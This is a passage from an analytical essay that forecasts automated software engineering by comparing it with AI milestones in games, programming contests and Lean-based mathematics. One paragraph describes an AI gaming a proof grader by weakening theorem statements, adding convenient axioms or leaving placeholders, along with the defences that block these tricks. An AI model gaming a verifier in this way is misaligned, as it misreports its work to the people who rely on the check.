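l = (z − v)² − **π**ᵀ log **p** + c‖θ‖²

The first term measures the error in predicting the game's result. The second moves the network's initial move probabilities towards those produced by the search, and the third keeps the parameters small. A better network improves the next search, which is then used to train the network further. AlphaZero passed Stockfish in chess after four hours of training and then won 28 and drew 72 of 100 games against it. The training time is a little misleading, since 5,000 specialized chips were generating games throughout.

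In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, which matters as much as the endless supply of games. The result of an even game carries one bit of information, while the result of a game with a 99% favorite carries about 0.08 bits on average. A beginner who practiced only against Kasparov would lose no matter how it played and learn almost nothing from the results. Under self-play, the difficulty rises as the learner improves, without anyone having to write harder exercises.

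Self-play in coding needs an opponent and a referee. One copy of a model could plant a bug in a working program and another could repair it, with the program's existing tests as referee. Rewarding the first copy for bugs that the second fixes about half the time would keep them well matched. This works because the original program serves as an answer key, so the model only learns to restore behavior that somebody has already specified. Attacking and defending computer systems is also a real contest, as is making a program faster without changing its output.

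The physiotherapy clinic's booking site has no such referee. A copy of the model could play the owner, but training would then reward satisfying the copy's guess at what an owner wants, and two copies can share a misunderstanding through a million rounds. In Go, a version that no longer makes a shared mistake can win games by exploiting it, so training puts at least some pressure on the model to stop making it.

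### Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Researchers used video games to test whether the method works with hidden information and long games. In Dota 2, two teams of five compete on a map that each side can only partly see. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, beat the world champions 2–0 on April 13, 2019, after ten months of training. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), it played against its latest version in 80% of its practice games and against older versions in the rest. Rewarding only wins gave the system feedback too rarely, so the team also rewarded events along the way, such as collecting resources.

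In the match, OpenAI Five could handle only 17 of the game's 117 heroes, the characters that players choose from, and hand-written scripts decided which items it bought. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 wins in which the human side abandoned the game.

Plain self-play worked less well in StarCraft II, a war game in which players build an economy and an army at once, because a program can cycle, learning strategy A to beat B, then C to beat A, then B again to beat C. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how DeepMind's AlphaStar trained against a league of almost 900 past and rival versions, some trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. AlphaStar also needed human games to learn from. In a simplified test, it reached an Elo of 1,540 with all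 its human data and 149 with none.

AlphaStar beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018, partly because it could give commands faster. Korzekwa (2019) counted the commands each side gave in combat in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*. AlphaStar sometimes averaged over 500 a minute for five seconds or more, with perfect accuracy, while professionals usually peaked at 200 to 350. DeepMind then limited its speed and its view of the map. The final version ranked above 99.8% of rated players on the official server, but it never showed that it could beat the very best.

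| Game | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Passes human rating record, 2006 | about 49 |
| Chess | Ordinary tournament player, late 1960s | Match win over Kasparov, 1997 | about 30 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Best human, 2017 | over 30 |
| Go | Strong amateur, about 2009 | Best human, 2017 | about 8 |
| Dota 2 | Game's release, 2013 | Match win over champions, restricted rules, 2019 | under 6 |
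| StarCraft | Beginner, 1998 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 20, best human not reached |
| StarCraft II | DeepMind announces its project, 2016 | Strong professional, 2018 | about 2 |

*Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa 2020) gives a figure of about twenty years, spanning two versions of the game. DeepMind's project took two years. For most of the twenty years, few well-funded groups were working on the problem, and the same is true of Go before DeepMind. Since AI companies already spend heavily on coding, the years of serious effort are the better guide to the pace, if games are a guide at all, though they come from much smaller samples.

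### The case for the analogy

Go is the best argument for using games as a precedent. Programs improved slowly for thirty years, and a forecaster who extended the trend of one stone a year would have expected a long wait before a program beat a professional. That happened in 2015, when developers combined search, a learning system and a great deal of computing power with an error-free signal of who had won. About two years later, the best humans had almost no chance against the strongest program.

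The gains didn't depend on anyone being able to say what good play is. Go players often can't explain why a move is good, and much of what experienced engineers know about software design is similarly hard to put into words. If AI can learn that kind of judgment through practice with reliable feedback, forecasters shouldn't assume it will be the last thing AI learns. The method also worked for more than one game. AlphaZero used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, apart from one adjustment for the number of legal moves, and surpassed the reference program in each within a day.

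One argument for using Go from 2015 as the precedent is that AI systems were already good at coding by 2026, and their developers have verifiers for part of the work and more computing power than DeepMind had. On that precedent, the Automated Coder could be a couple of years away. A skeptic can reply that the jump in coding has already happened. Epoch AI found a single step up when reasoning models arrived and a faster but fairly steady trend afterwards. If that step was the equivalent of AlphaGo, current trends already include it, and a forecaster who adds another jump counts it twice.

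### Where the analogy fails

Games score well on evidence but poorly on resemblance to coding under the seven questions for judging a precedent. The most familiar difference is that games have a complete specification and a perfect verifier of the result.

Changing rules were a manageable obstacle for OpenAI's Dota 2 team. The game's publisher kept altering it, and OpenAI changed its own training setup too, so about every two weeks the team transferred the old network's skills into a modified one, a technique it called surgery. The team switched to one new version of the game only eight days before playing the champions. But destroying the enemy's base won the game in every version, whereas a software client, such as a clinic's owner, may change the goal after seeing a draft.

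Board games require far less output than coding, but video games can require a similar amount. A chess player chooses among about 35 legal moves, and a game lasts about 80 moves, so an entire game contains about 410 bits, as much raw data as a single line of code. In Dota 2, each of the five heroes makes about 20,000 choices from at least 8,000 options, which comes to more than 30 kilobytes per hero, or several hundred lines. A system can therefore learn to make very long chains of decisions. But a Dota 2 game is self-contained, while a change to a company's software has to fit code, users and plans that the model may never have seen.

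Games are easy to practice in large numbers, and unmet forecasts about Go suggest that this matters a lot. Asterisk's table of expert predictions includes a program that defeats the best Go players after only about 50,000 training games, roughly as many as a professional plays. AlphaGo Zero played millions. In 2016 the median expert expected the 50,000-game milestone around 2024, but by 2022 the median forecast had moved to 2032. AlphaGo Zero's training speed is therefore a poor guide for tasks that are hard to practice many times, such as month-long software projects.

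Game milestones differ most from automated software engineering in what counts as success. Deep Blue's team prepared for six games against one man, and OpenAI Five won with only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes in play. A company that could automate the same fraction of its kinds of coding work would not replace its whole engineering staff with AI. Match results are about as well defined as measures can be, and Grace warned in 2013 that progress on well-defined measures tends to overstate the progress people care about, partly because developers optimize for them.

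### Games that held out

Exact scoring was not always enough for a program to learn a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, a 1984 video game, the player gets no points until completing a long and precise series of moves. A DeepMind program that learned dozens of Atari games scored zero on it in 2015, because its random attempts never earned a point it could learn from. In 2018 researchers at Uber passed expert human scores with a program that saved promising positions and returned to them to explore further. By 2020 a DeepMind system beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set. Coding agents can use the Uber program's method, since they can save a project's state and return to it.

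NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, creates a new dungeon each time, and death ends the game. In a 2021 competition, hand-written programs did better than learned ones, but no program finished the game. Late in 2024, the best language model in one benchmark got less than 2% of the way through on average. In July 2025, the ARC Prize Foundation, which creates tests of general reasoning, previewed puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal by acting. People could solve them, but leading models at the time scored about zero. These results predate much of the recent progress in AI, so they don't show whether the games are still hard for AI. Of the games in this section, the puzzle games are the most like a vague software request, because both require working out the specification.

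Angry Birds is a game in which the player slings birds at towers. In 2016 experts expected AI to beat the best human players by 2020, and were 90% sure it would happen by the time Asterisk scored their forecasts, but it had not. The 2022 panel still thought it was the milestone most likely to be reached first. The game's score is exact, so difficulty verifying success can't explain the delay. A lack of interest might explain it, though coding doesn't have that problem. No large laboratory had the reasons to pursue Angry Birds that DeepMind had for Go.

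### Beating a superhuman program

In 2022 researchers trained a program solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although ordinary amateurs could beat it easily. It won mainly by surrounding a ring-shaped group of KataGo's stones, and KataGo did not recognize the danger until too late. In early 2023 an American amateur used the method by hand and won 14 of 15 games against a top program. A later study tried several defenses, including extra training against the attack, but newly trained attackers got past all of them.

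Elo ratings cannot describe a cycle in which the amateur beats the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the amateur who doesn't know the trick. A rating summarizes results against the usual opponents, so it doesn't reveal a weakness that none of them look for. An earlier sign of this problem came in January 2019, when one of the professionals AlphaStar had beaten found a flaw in how a modified version handled its army and exploited it to win. Vinyals and colleagues note that their later tests on the public server did not measure how AlphaStar would hold up against people who played it repeatedly. OpenAI Five lost only 42 of its public games, to 29 teams.

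Software has to withstand people who search for its weak points, so a coding system with an excellent average score could still write programs that a patient attacker can break. This is a reason to expect the Automated Coder later than average scores suggest, but it may not be a strong one, since companies already employ human engineers who write insecure code.

### People and engines together

After losing to Deep Blue, Kasparov promoted a form of chess in which each player consults an engine. In 2005 an online tournament allowed any mixture of people and machines, and two American amateurs with ordinary computers won, ahead of grandmasters who also had engines. The amateurs were skilled at running several engines and knowing when to trust each one. Human help seems to have stopped mattering around 2014, though the evidence comes from only a few tournaments. Today a person who overrides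 a top engine usually makes the play worse.

On those dates, people remained useful for about 17 years after the Deep Blue match, or 8 years after engines passed the human rating record. Those years came after chess had reached its equivalent of the Automated Coder, which requires a company to prefer AI without engineers to engineers without AI. A chess team would have preferred engines without people to people without engines once engines were stronger, somewhere between 1997 and 2006, while human advice was still improving the engines' play. The chess record is therefore not evidence that the Automated Coder will arrive a decade or so after AI overtakes the best programmers.

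Programmers may remain useful alongside AI for longer than chess players did. The rules of chess define winning, so a person working with an engine could contribute only better moves. A person working with a coding system also decides what the software is for, and the system can't make that decision unnecessary just by writing better code.

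## Programming contests

Programming contests resemble software engineering more closely than board games do, because the contestants write code. AI went from the level of an average contestant to first place at the university world finals in about three and a half years. But contest organizers define in advance exactly what counts as a right answer, just as the rules of chess and Go define what counts as a win.

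*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) describes the usual format. Individuals or teams get five to ten problems and about three hours. They submit each program to a server, which runs it on hidden tests and reports whether it passed them all, but not necessarily why it failed. Wrong submissions and slow solving incur penalties. Much of the evidence on AI comes from Codeforces, a website that holds weekly contests with tens of thousands of entrants and gives competitors a rating similar to Elo.

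### One small problem

Li and colleagues reprint a Codeforces problem of medium difficulty called "Backspace". The program receives two strings of lowercase letters, s and t. A typist goes through s from left to right, and at each letter either types it or presses Backspace instead, which deletes the last letter still on the screen. The program must determine whether the typist can end up with t. If s is "ababa" and t is "ba", the answer is yes, because the typist can press Backspace in place of the first and fourth letters, but for the same s the answer is no if t is "bb".

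The statement also specifies details that a client would rarely think of. Backspace does nothing when the screen is empty. Each string has at most 100,000 letters, and the strings in one test file total at most 200,000. The program may print "YES" or "NO" in any mix of upper and lower case, and it has two seconds and 256 megabytes of memory.

Trying every combination of typing and deleting works for short strings, but a string of 100,000 letters has 2^100,000 combinations. A fast program starts from the end. If the last letters of s and t match, it keeps the letter and moves back one place in both. If they differ, the typist must have pressed Backspace instead of typing that letter of s, which also deletes an earlier letter, so the program skips two letters of s. The answer is yes if t runs out first, since the typist can press Backspace for everything left over at the start of s. With "ababa"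 and "bb", the last letters differ, so the program skips two letters and compares the second "a" from the left with "b". Those differ too, so it skips to the first "a", which also differs from "b". Then s runs out, so the answer is no.

The difficulty of a contest problem lies in finding the method. A contestant doesn't need to ask the organizers what they want, and can check a fast program without the hidden tests by comparing its output with that of a slow program that tries every combination. A ten-letter string has only 1,024 combinations, so the contestant can compare the two programs on thousands of short strings. Nobody can check the clinic's booking site this way, because the owner hasn't decided what counts as correct.

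### From the median to first place

The crossing starts with AlphaCode, which Google DeepMind announced on February 2, 2022. Its paper *Competitive programming with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that in simulated entries to ten recent Codeforces contests, the system's average rank was in the top 54.3%, slightly below the median. Li and colleagues estimated its rating at 1,238. They note that contestants are a self-selected group, so an ordinary contestant is probably better at these puzzles than an ordinary programmer. Google DeepMind's *AlphaCode 2 Technical Report* (December 2023) reports that the new system solved 43% of 77 recent problems, compared with 25% for the original, and ranked above an estimated 85% of entrants.

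OpenAI then reached higher ratings with general models. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) simulated Codeforces contests held after the models' training data ended. GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering, had a rating of 808. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1 reached 1,258 and 1,673, and an early version of o3 reached 2,724, above 99.8% of competitors. The best rating rose by 1,486 points in the three years from AlphaCode to o3, or nearly 500 a year. Chess programs gained about fifty points a year, though chess ratings use a different scale.

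Live contests were harder at first. A version of o1 with extra training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students, and finished at the 49th percentile. The same system reached the 98th percentile on Codeforces. Percentiles depend on who competes, and each country sends only a few selected students to the IOI. At the 2025 IOI, an OpenAI system placed sixth when ranked with the 330 human contestants, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score*.

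The International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) held its World Finals in Baku on September 4, 2025. Teams of three university students share one computer for five hours. St. Petersburg State University won by solving 11 of the 12 problems (ICPC, 2025). OpenAI's system solved all 12, with GPT-5 answering 11 and an experimental reasoning model answering the last. Willison reports that the system could run code but had no internet access. Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10, which would have placed it second (Lin and Cheng, 2025). It also solved a problem that no human team solved. The organizers confirmed that Google's programs were correct but did not examine the system that wrote them.

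The 2026 ICPC finals have not produced a result yet. They were scheduled for November 2026, but ICPC's site now gives April 2027. Two other contests did take place, one of them the AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan, which bring together many of the world's best individual competitors. An OpenAI system solved all five problems there and scored 8,300 points, while the human winner scored 4,300. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that the system needed about three hours for the fourth problem. An OpenAI researcher said that six months earlier it could not have solved most of the set.

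At the IOI in August, the best of nearly 400 contestants scored 498.27 out of 600, according to Global Times' *China tops medal table at International Olympiad in Informatics* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 535.4 for a specialized Nvidia system that worked on the problems during the contest, in a run the IOI did not supervise. Five later runs of a more general version scored between 495.0 and 545.8, so the lead over the best human was modest.

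| Date | System and contest | Standing against people | Years since AlphaCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | AlphaCode, Codeforces (simulated) | Slightly below the median | 0 |
| December 2023 | AlphaCode 2, Codeforces (simulated) | 85th percentile | 1.8 |
| September 2024 | Specialized o1, IOI | 49th percentile | 2.6 |
| February 2025 | Early o3, Codeforces (simulated) | 99.8th percentile | 3.0 |
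| August 2025 | OpenAI system, IOI | Sixth | 3.5 |
| September 2025 | OpenAI system, ICPC World Finals | First, 12 problems to 11 | 3.6 |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI system, AtCoder finals | First, 8,300 points to 4,300 | about 4.4 |
| August 2026 | Nvidia system, IOI | First, 535.4 points to 498.27 | 4.5 |

The crossing time from AlphaCode to the Baku finals is three years and seven months. It is nearly four and a half years if the endpoint is a win over the best individuals, on AtCoder, instead of over student teams. Among IOI contestants, AI went from the median to above the winner in about two years, although different companies built the first and last systems. So the crossing takes between two and four and a half years, depending mostly on how strong an "ordinary" contestant is supposed to be.

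The 2025 results also took more than a single answer from a single model. *LiveOIBench* tested 34 models on recent olympiad problems and found that GPT-5 beat most contestants but not the top medalists. By November 19, 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on the olympiad problems in Vals AI's *IOI* (2026), for only $5 to $7 per test.

### From mass sampling to learned reasoning

AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2 made up for weak models by generating a very large number of candidate programs. AlphaCode 2 wrote up to a million programs for each problem and ran them on the example in the problem statement, which eliminated about 95%. It then had to choose among the remaining 50,000 or so, because only ten submissions were allowed. A separate model generated new test inputs, and the system grouped programs that gave the same outputs to avoid submitting several that behaved alike. Another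 model then chose the most promising program from each of the ten largest groups.

The share of problems solved rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in samples. A better underlying model helped far more than extra samples. AlphaCode 2 needed about 100 samples to match what AlphaCode did with a million. Its developers still considered it too costly to use at scale and too dependent on filtering out bad programs.

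OpenAI's 2024 olympiad entry ran into the second problem. It generated 10,000 candidates for each part of a problem and picked 50 to submit, scoring 213 points. Picking at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI later raised the limit to 10,000 submissions, the system scored 362, just above the gold threshold, so it had generated programs good enough for gold but failed to select them.

Reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning removed much of that difficulty. OpenAI trained o3 further than o1 and gave it no hand-built strategy for programming. During training, o3 developed the check described above for "Backspace", writing a slow program simple enough to trust and comparing its answers with the fast program's. It scored 396 on the 2024 olympiad problems within the 50-submission limit. The check works because a complete specification lets the model build its own verifier for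 small cases. Contest problems therefore belong largely in Greenblatt's first tier, the tasks that an AI can check for itself.

Ficek and colleagues measured the steps separately on a small model. Imitating solutions written by a stronger model raised the small model's single-attempt score on the 2025 olympiad from 22% to 47% of the points. Reinforcement learning added less than two percentage points. They suggest this is partly because a model learns from a pass/fail reward only when a batch of attempts at a problem includes both successes and failures, much as it learns most from self-play when the players are evenly matched. The largest remaining gain came from submitting programs, reading the scores and trying again, which raised the model's score from 291 points to 468 over five rounds.

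The kind of feedback also mattered. Both tested models kept improving through all five rounds on IOI problems, which give partial scores, but stopped improving after two or three rounds on ICPC problems, where a solution is only accepted or rejected. This fits Keles's argument that a model needs a check that measures progress as well as success.

### Why contests may be a good guide

The systems winning programming contests are closely related to those companies use for engineering, unlike chess engines, which can only play chess. OpenAI says it did not train its 2025 entries specifically for each event, and its 2026 AtCoder system ran a model comparable to GPT-5.6, which it released the same week. The work on contests also resembles today's work on coding in its funding and computing power. The same companies did it in the same years, with methods they were also applying to engineering.

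The order of events also supports the analogy. Within about half a year of the Baku finals, Greenblatt was getting months' worth of work from AI on software projects whose results were easy to check. A forecaster who took the contest results seriously, rather than dismissing them as puzzle-solving, would have expected something like that.

The similarity of contest problems to training data, which critics often cite, can't fully explain the models' results, because they also solve new problems that defeat nearly everyone. 网易's *冠军熬到109分钟才过的题，GPT 12分钟交对，Claude先写暴力验自己* (2026), on the Chinese portal NetEase, reports a test using a problem from a Codeforces contest held on November 21, 2026, after the models' training had ended. Of 519 contestants in the site's top division, 11 attempted the problem and one solved it, 109 minutes into the contest. GPT-6.2 Astra returned a program in under 13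 minutes and Gemini 4 Neon in under 16. Both programs gave the same answers as a slow but certain program on 10,000 small cases, and the same answers as each other on six large ones. The models had only this problem to solve, while the contestants had seven in two hours, and the testers, not Codeforces, graded the programs.

In a first run with its tools turned off, Claude Opus 5.5 returned no solution. It stopped at a command to write the slow program, which would have let it check a guess before relying on it. This is good practice for an engineer, but it requires a way to check.

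### What a contest leaves out

A contest program starts from an empty file, runs to a few hundred lines at most and has no further use once the judge accepts it. A company's engineers mostly change large systems that other people wrote, and others will later have to change their work. A contestant loses nothing by writing unreadable code, but the low quality of the code from Greenblatt's long projects would matter to whoever had to maintain it.

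Contest requirements never change either, and an IOI contestant may submit 50 programs for each problem and get a score each time, whereas few customers would grade 50 drafts. The Nvidia system used the submission allowance, writing up to 1,000 candidate programs for a problem in its final round and drawing on as many as 760 high-end chips.

Contest problems also have unusually good tests. Li and colleagues found that 30–60% of the programs that passed the tests in earlier collections were wrong, because the collections lacked many of the tests. Adding tests cut this to 4%. The comparable figure was about 20% for the repository tasks that Yu and colleagues examined, so even professional projects with existing test suites are worse for training than well-tested contest problems.

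Past contests supply many practice problems much like the new ones. Ficek and colleagues collected 22,000 problems from two decades of competitions, each with runnable tests. AlphaCode 2 trained on about 15,000 problems and 30 million human solutions. New contest problems differ in detail but use a common set of techniques, and human contestants study the same material. No comparable collection exists for the decisions involved in one company's software.

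Specialized practice can raise contest results without making a model a better engineer. After training on contest problems, Nvidia's small model scored 48.5% on a single attempt at the 2025 olympiad. A model with about 18 times as many active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses for any one word) had scored 45.5% before its own contest training. *Nemotron-Cascade 2 (2026)* describes another model of the same small size that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 IOI and ICPC problems by March 2026. These scores don't show that a small model could do a large one's engineering work, and Ficek and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold beyond contests. Contest results from general models without special training are better evidence about software engineering.

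### Did contest scores rise before repository scores?

If contest strength is an early sign of engineering strength, contest ratings should rise first and scores on real code should follow in later models. OpenAI's 2025 paper allows a direct check because it reports results for the same series of models on Codeforces and on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from public code repositories, graded by imperfect automatic tests. It also reports results for three of the models on HackerRank Astra, a set of 65 small software projects that each span several files.

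| Change of model | Codeforces rating | SWE-bench Verified | HackerRank Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o1-preview | +450 | +8.1 points | +10.0 points |
| o1-preview to o1 | +415 | +8.6 points | +3.0 points |
| o1 to o3 | +1,051 | +22.8 points | no result |

On SWE-bench Verified, each percentage point gained came with 56 points of contest rating in the first step, 48 in the second and 46 in the third. The two skills rose together at nearly the same relative pace. If contest skill had a lead, it was shorter than the gap between successive models, which was a matter of months. The Astra results support the analogy less, because the score rose less than a third as much in the second step as in the first, although the gain in contest rating was almost as large.

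Three steps from one company are thin evidence, and OpenAI ran o1-preview with different supporting software because it had not trained that model to use tools. The pattern also can't continue indefinitely, because percentages, unlike ratings, can't exceed 100. Still, the pattern doesn't support predicting the date of the same progress on repositories by adding a fixed delay to the date of a contest result.

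For final milestones, however, contests appear to have been ahead by at least fifteen months. AI outscored the best human team in September 2025, and as far as outsiders can tell, the Automated Coder had still not arrived in December 2026. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's estimate of how much AI speeds up coding was only a tenth of the level he associates with that milestone.

AI took three and a half years after AlphaCode's announcement in 2022 to cross the human range in programming contests. Software engineering could still match that pace if its crossing is measured from when AI first matched an ordinary professional engineer, perhaps in 2025 or 2026. Measuring from AlphaCode's announcement would imply that software engineering is slower, because nearly five years have passed, but AlphaCode was nowhere near the level of an ordinary professional engineer.

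## Formal proof and mathematics

Even carefully made contest tests let a few wrong programs through. Mathematics has a stricter check, because a computer can check each step of a proof written in a suitable formal language. Most mathematicians still write proofs in ordinary language, which other mathematicians judge by reading. AI has become very good at both kinds of proof in about two years. A forecaster should keep the two records apart, because formal proof shows how fast AI improves with an almost perfect verifier, while ordinary-language proof shows whether training still works when the judge is a reader who can be wrong.

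### What a proof checker checks

Lean, the most widely used proof checker in mathematics, is a programming language in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs. Leonardo de Moura created it, and it dates from 2013, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026). Here is a complete theorem with its proof:

```
theorem double_is_even (n : Nat) : ∃ k, n + n = 2 * k := ⟨n, by omega⟩
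```

The text before `:=` is the statement that for every natural number n there is a number k such that n + n = 2k, so doubling a number always gives an even one. The text after `:=` is the proof, which uses n as k and calls `omega`, a command that settles simple arithmetic. If the proof used n + 1 instead, Lean would reject it, since for n = 3, 3 + 3 isn't 2 × 4.

`omega` is a complicated program, but it has to produce a full proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. A bug in `omega` therefore can't get a false theorem accepted, though a bug in the kernel can. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, adds that people can export a proof and check it independently. Lean is not quite a perfect verifier. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, links to the developers' account of one kernel bug, published that August. An AI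 can also get a file past a careless grader by weakening the statement, adding a convenient axiom, or leaving in `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, block all of these automatically by freezing the statement and allowing only listed axioms.

Lean can't check whether the statement matches what its writer meant. If someone types `k` instead of `2 * k` in the theorem above, the theorem means only that n + n equals some number, and Lean will accept a one-line proof of it, still under the name `double_is_even`. Xena gives a subtler example, a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which holds that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 makes the two-line version false.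 That mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the statement, but a statement that is true and weaker than intended can be proved without anyone noticing the mistake.

An expert can usually spot an error in a short statement, but some statements are very long. Experts have checked the definitions in Lean's standard mathematics library by hand, but the library lacks many of the concepts that advanced theorems need. One draft statement of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem, depends on more than 10,000 further lines. The startup Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what that statement means, and one post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that Axiom's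 system proved the theorem, because a wrong definition of a group would probably have made the list incorrect and the proof impossible.

### Scores in formal proof

The main benchmarks have been two sets of contest problems stated in Lean. miniF2F contains olympiad-style problems, and PutnamBench has 672 problems from the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (Requena, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports that AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that builds a proof line by line and checks each step in Lean, reached the top of miniF2F but proved only 56% of PutnamBench. Other systems soon did much better. The scores below come from the two papers.

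| Date | System | PutnamBench problems proved |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Seed-Prover | 50.4% |
| September 2025 | Hilbert | 70.0% |
| December 2025 | Seed-Prover 1.5 | 87.9% |
| January 2026 | Aleph Prover | 99.4% |
| October 2026 | Top of the public ranking | 100% |

The share of Putnam problems proved rose from half to nearly all in six months, but the systems used very different amounts of computing. Hilbert proved 70% with up to 1,840 attempts per problem and about 46% with one attempt. Goedel-Prover-V2, a small open model from August 2025, proved 13%. Putnam problems are also public, and Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that their model may have seen informal solutions in training. New contests partly address that concern, and Axiom's system also proved all six problems from the July 2026 olympiad.

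Requena and colleagues built a simple prover piece by piece to find out which parts improve its scores. They started with a general language model that wrote each proof in one go. Extra independent attempts hardly helped on the difficult theorems. Returning Lean's error messages so that the model could revise its proof helped more than any other addition. Letting it keep notes on its failed attempts helped second most, and letting it search the library helped least. This fits Greenblatt's claim that much of a verifier's value comes from the model using it while it works. Specialized training now seems to matter less. Ganguly and colleagues' prover solved 669 of the 672 problems using Claude Fable 5, a commercial model that they did not train further.

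Lean shows at once whether a proof step is valid, but a poor plan for dividing up the proof may cause trouble only many steps later. Software engineers also find out late that a design is bad. Success on long proofs is therefore some evidence that AI can cope with delayed feedback on its plans, at least if a reliable check comes at the end. One such proof, Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, is 13 million lines long. The Xena post reports that compiling it took a borrowed machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

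### The olympiad, with and without Lean

In 2024 AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students. AlphaGeometry 2, a companion system for geometry, solved a fourth, and their combined score reached silver-medal standard. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* recommends analyzing AlphaProof separately from language models, because it writes only Lean and does only mathematics.

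In July 2025 language models reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, writing their proofs in ordinary language. According to the company announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, OpenAI's model solved five problems in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access, and scored 35 points out of 42. Three former medalists graded each proof and had to agree on the grade. A Google DeepMind model also solved five problems, and the olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs.

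Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that these results were less informative than they looked. The five problems the models solved were fairly easy by olympiad standards and the sixth was very hard, which left little room to show progress in between. In 2024, AlphaProof had solved a much harder problem than any of the five, so the gold medals didn't show that language models had caught up with it.

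There was less room for doubt a year later. Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, reports that a model from the Chinese social media company RedNote scored full marks in July 2026. Huawei also announced a perfect score, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). Only seven of the 666 human contestants did as well. AI went from a silver medal to the level of the best contestants in two years. Those two years don't include the time AI took to reach silver-medal level, which is already well above the ordinary contestant.

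### Research mathematics in 2026

Olympiad contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem, while research can take months or years. Willison quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who in July 2025 listed long-term planning, consistency and unclear rewards among the likely obstacles to AI doing good research mathematics on its own. Litt said some of these might soon be solved, and over the next fifteen months AI began to produce many research results.

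In February 2026 OpenAI published attempts at all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research-level questions written by experts. For some problems, people chose the best of a few attempts, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*. At least five of the proofs were probably right, but experts found a mistake in one that the company had been confident about, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reports. Formal methods avoid such mistakes, provided the theorem is stated correctly. By May, Axiom's prover could translate a problem into Lean on its own, and in some cases it proved an open research problem in roughly 24 hours, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

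In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing open problems. Finding all ten solutions cost about $2,000 in tokens, the units of text by which companies bill for model use. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with results on 372 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the number of problems the model had tried at about 4,000. OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. So the model fully solved roughly 6% of the open problems it was given.

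About 45% of the papers came with Lean code. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had broken an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on the same construction. OpenAI also repaired fourteen others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for frontier mathematics. Three withdrawals are too few to compare papers with and without Lean code, but Lean catches sign errors that a human reader can miss.

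Of the 290 results in the release that came with Lean code, Xena counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. When the Xena post appeared in November, nobody had yet systematically checked the other Lean statements against the papers, although the post's author saw no reason to expect failures.

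A similar gap appeared in December, when OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing an exotic sphere, a space with the same overall shape as the ordinary four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted the proof for one such sphere, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The six accompanying papers also argue that there are infinitely many, but that claim rests on ordinary-language proof.

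In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Lean experts Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) say they think AI could greatly help a coordinated effort to put mathematics into Lean. They expect a hasty effort to waste resources at best, and more probably to do lasting damage. Software engineers face a similar risk in large code bases, where later work has to build on definitions chosen early on.

### Learning from a fuzzy judge

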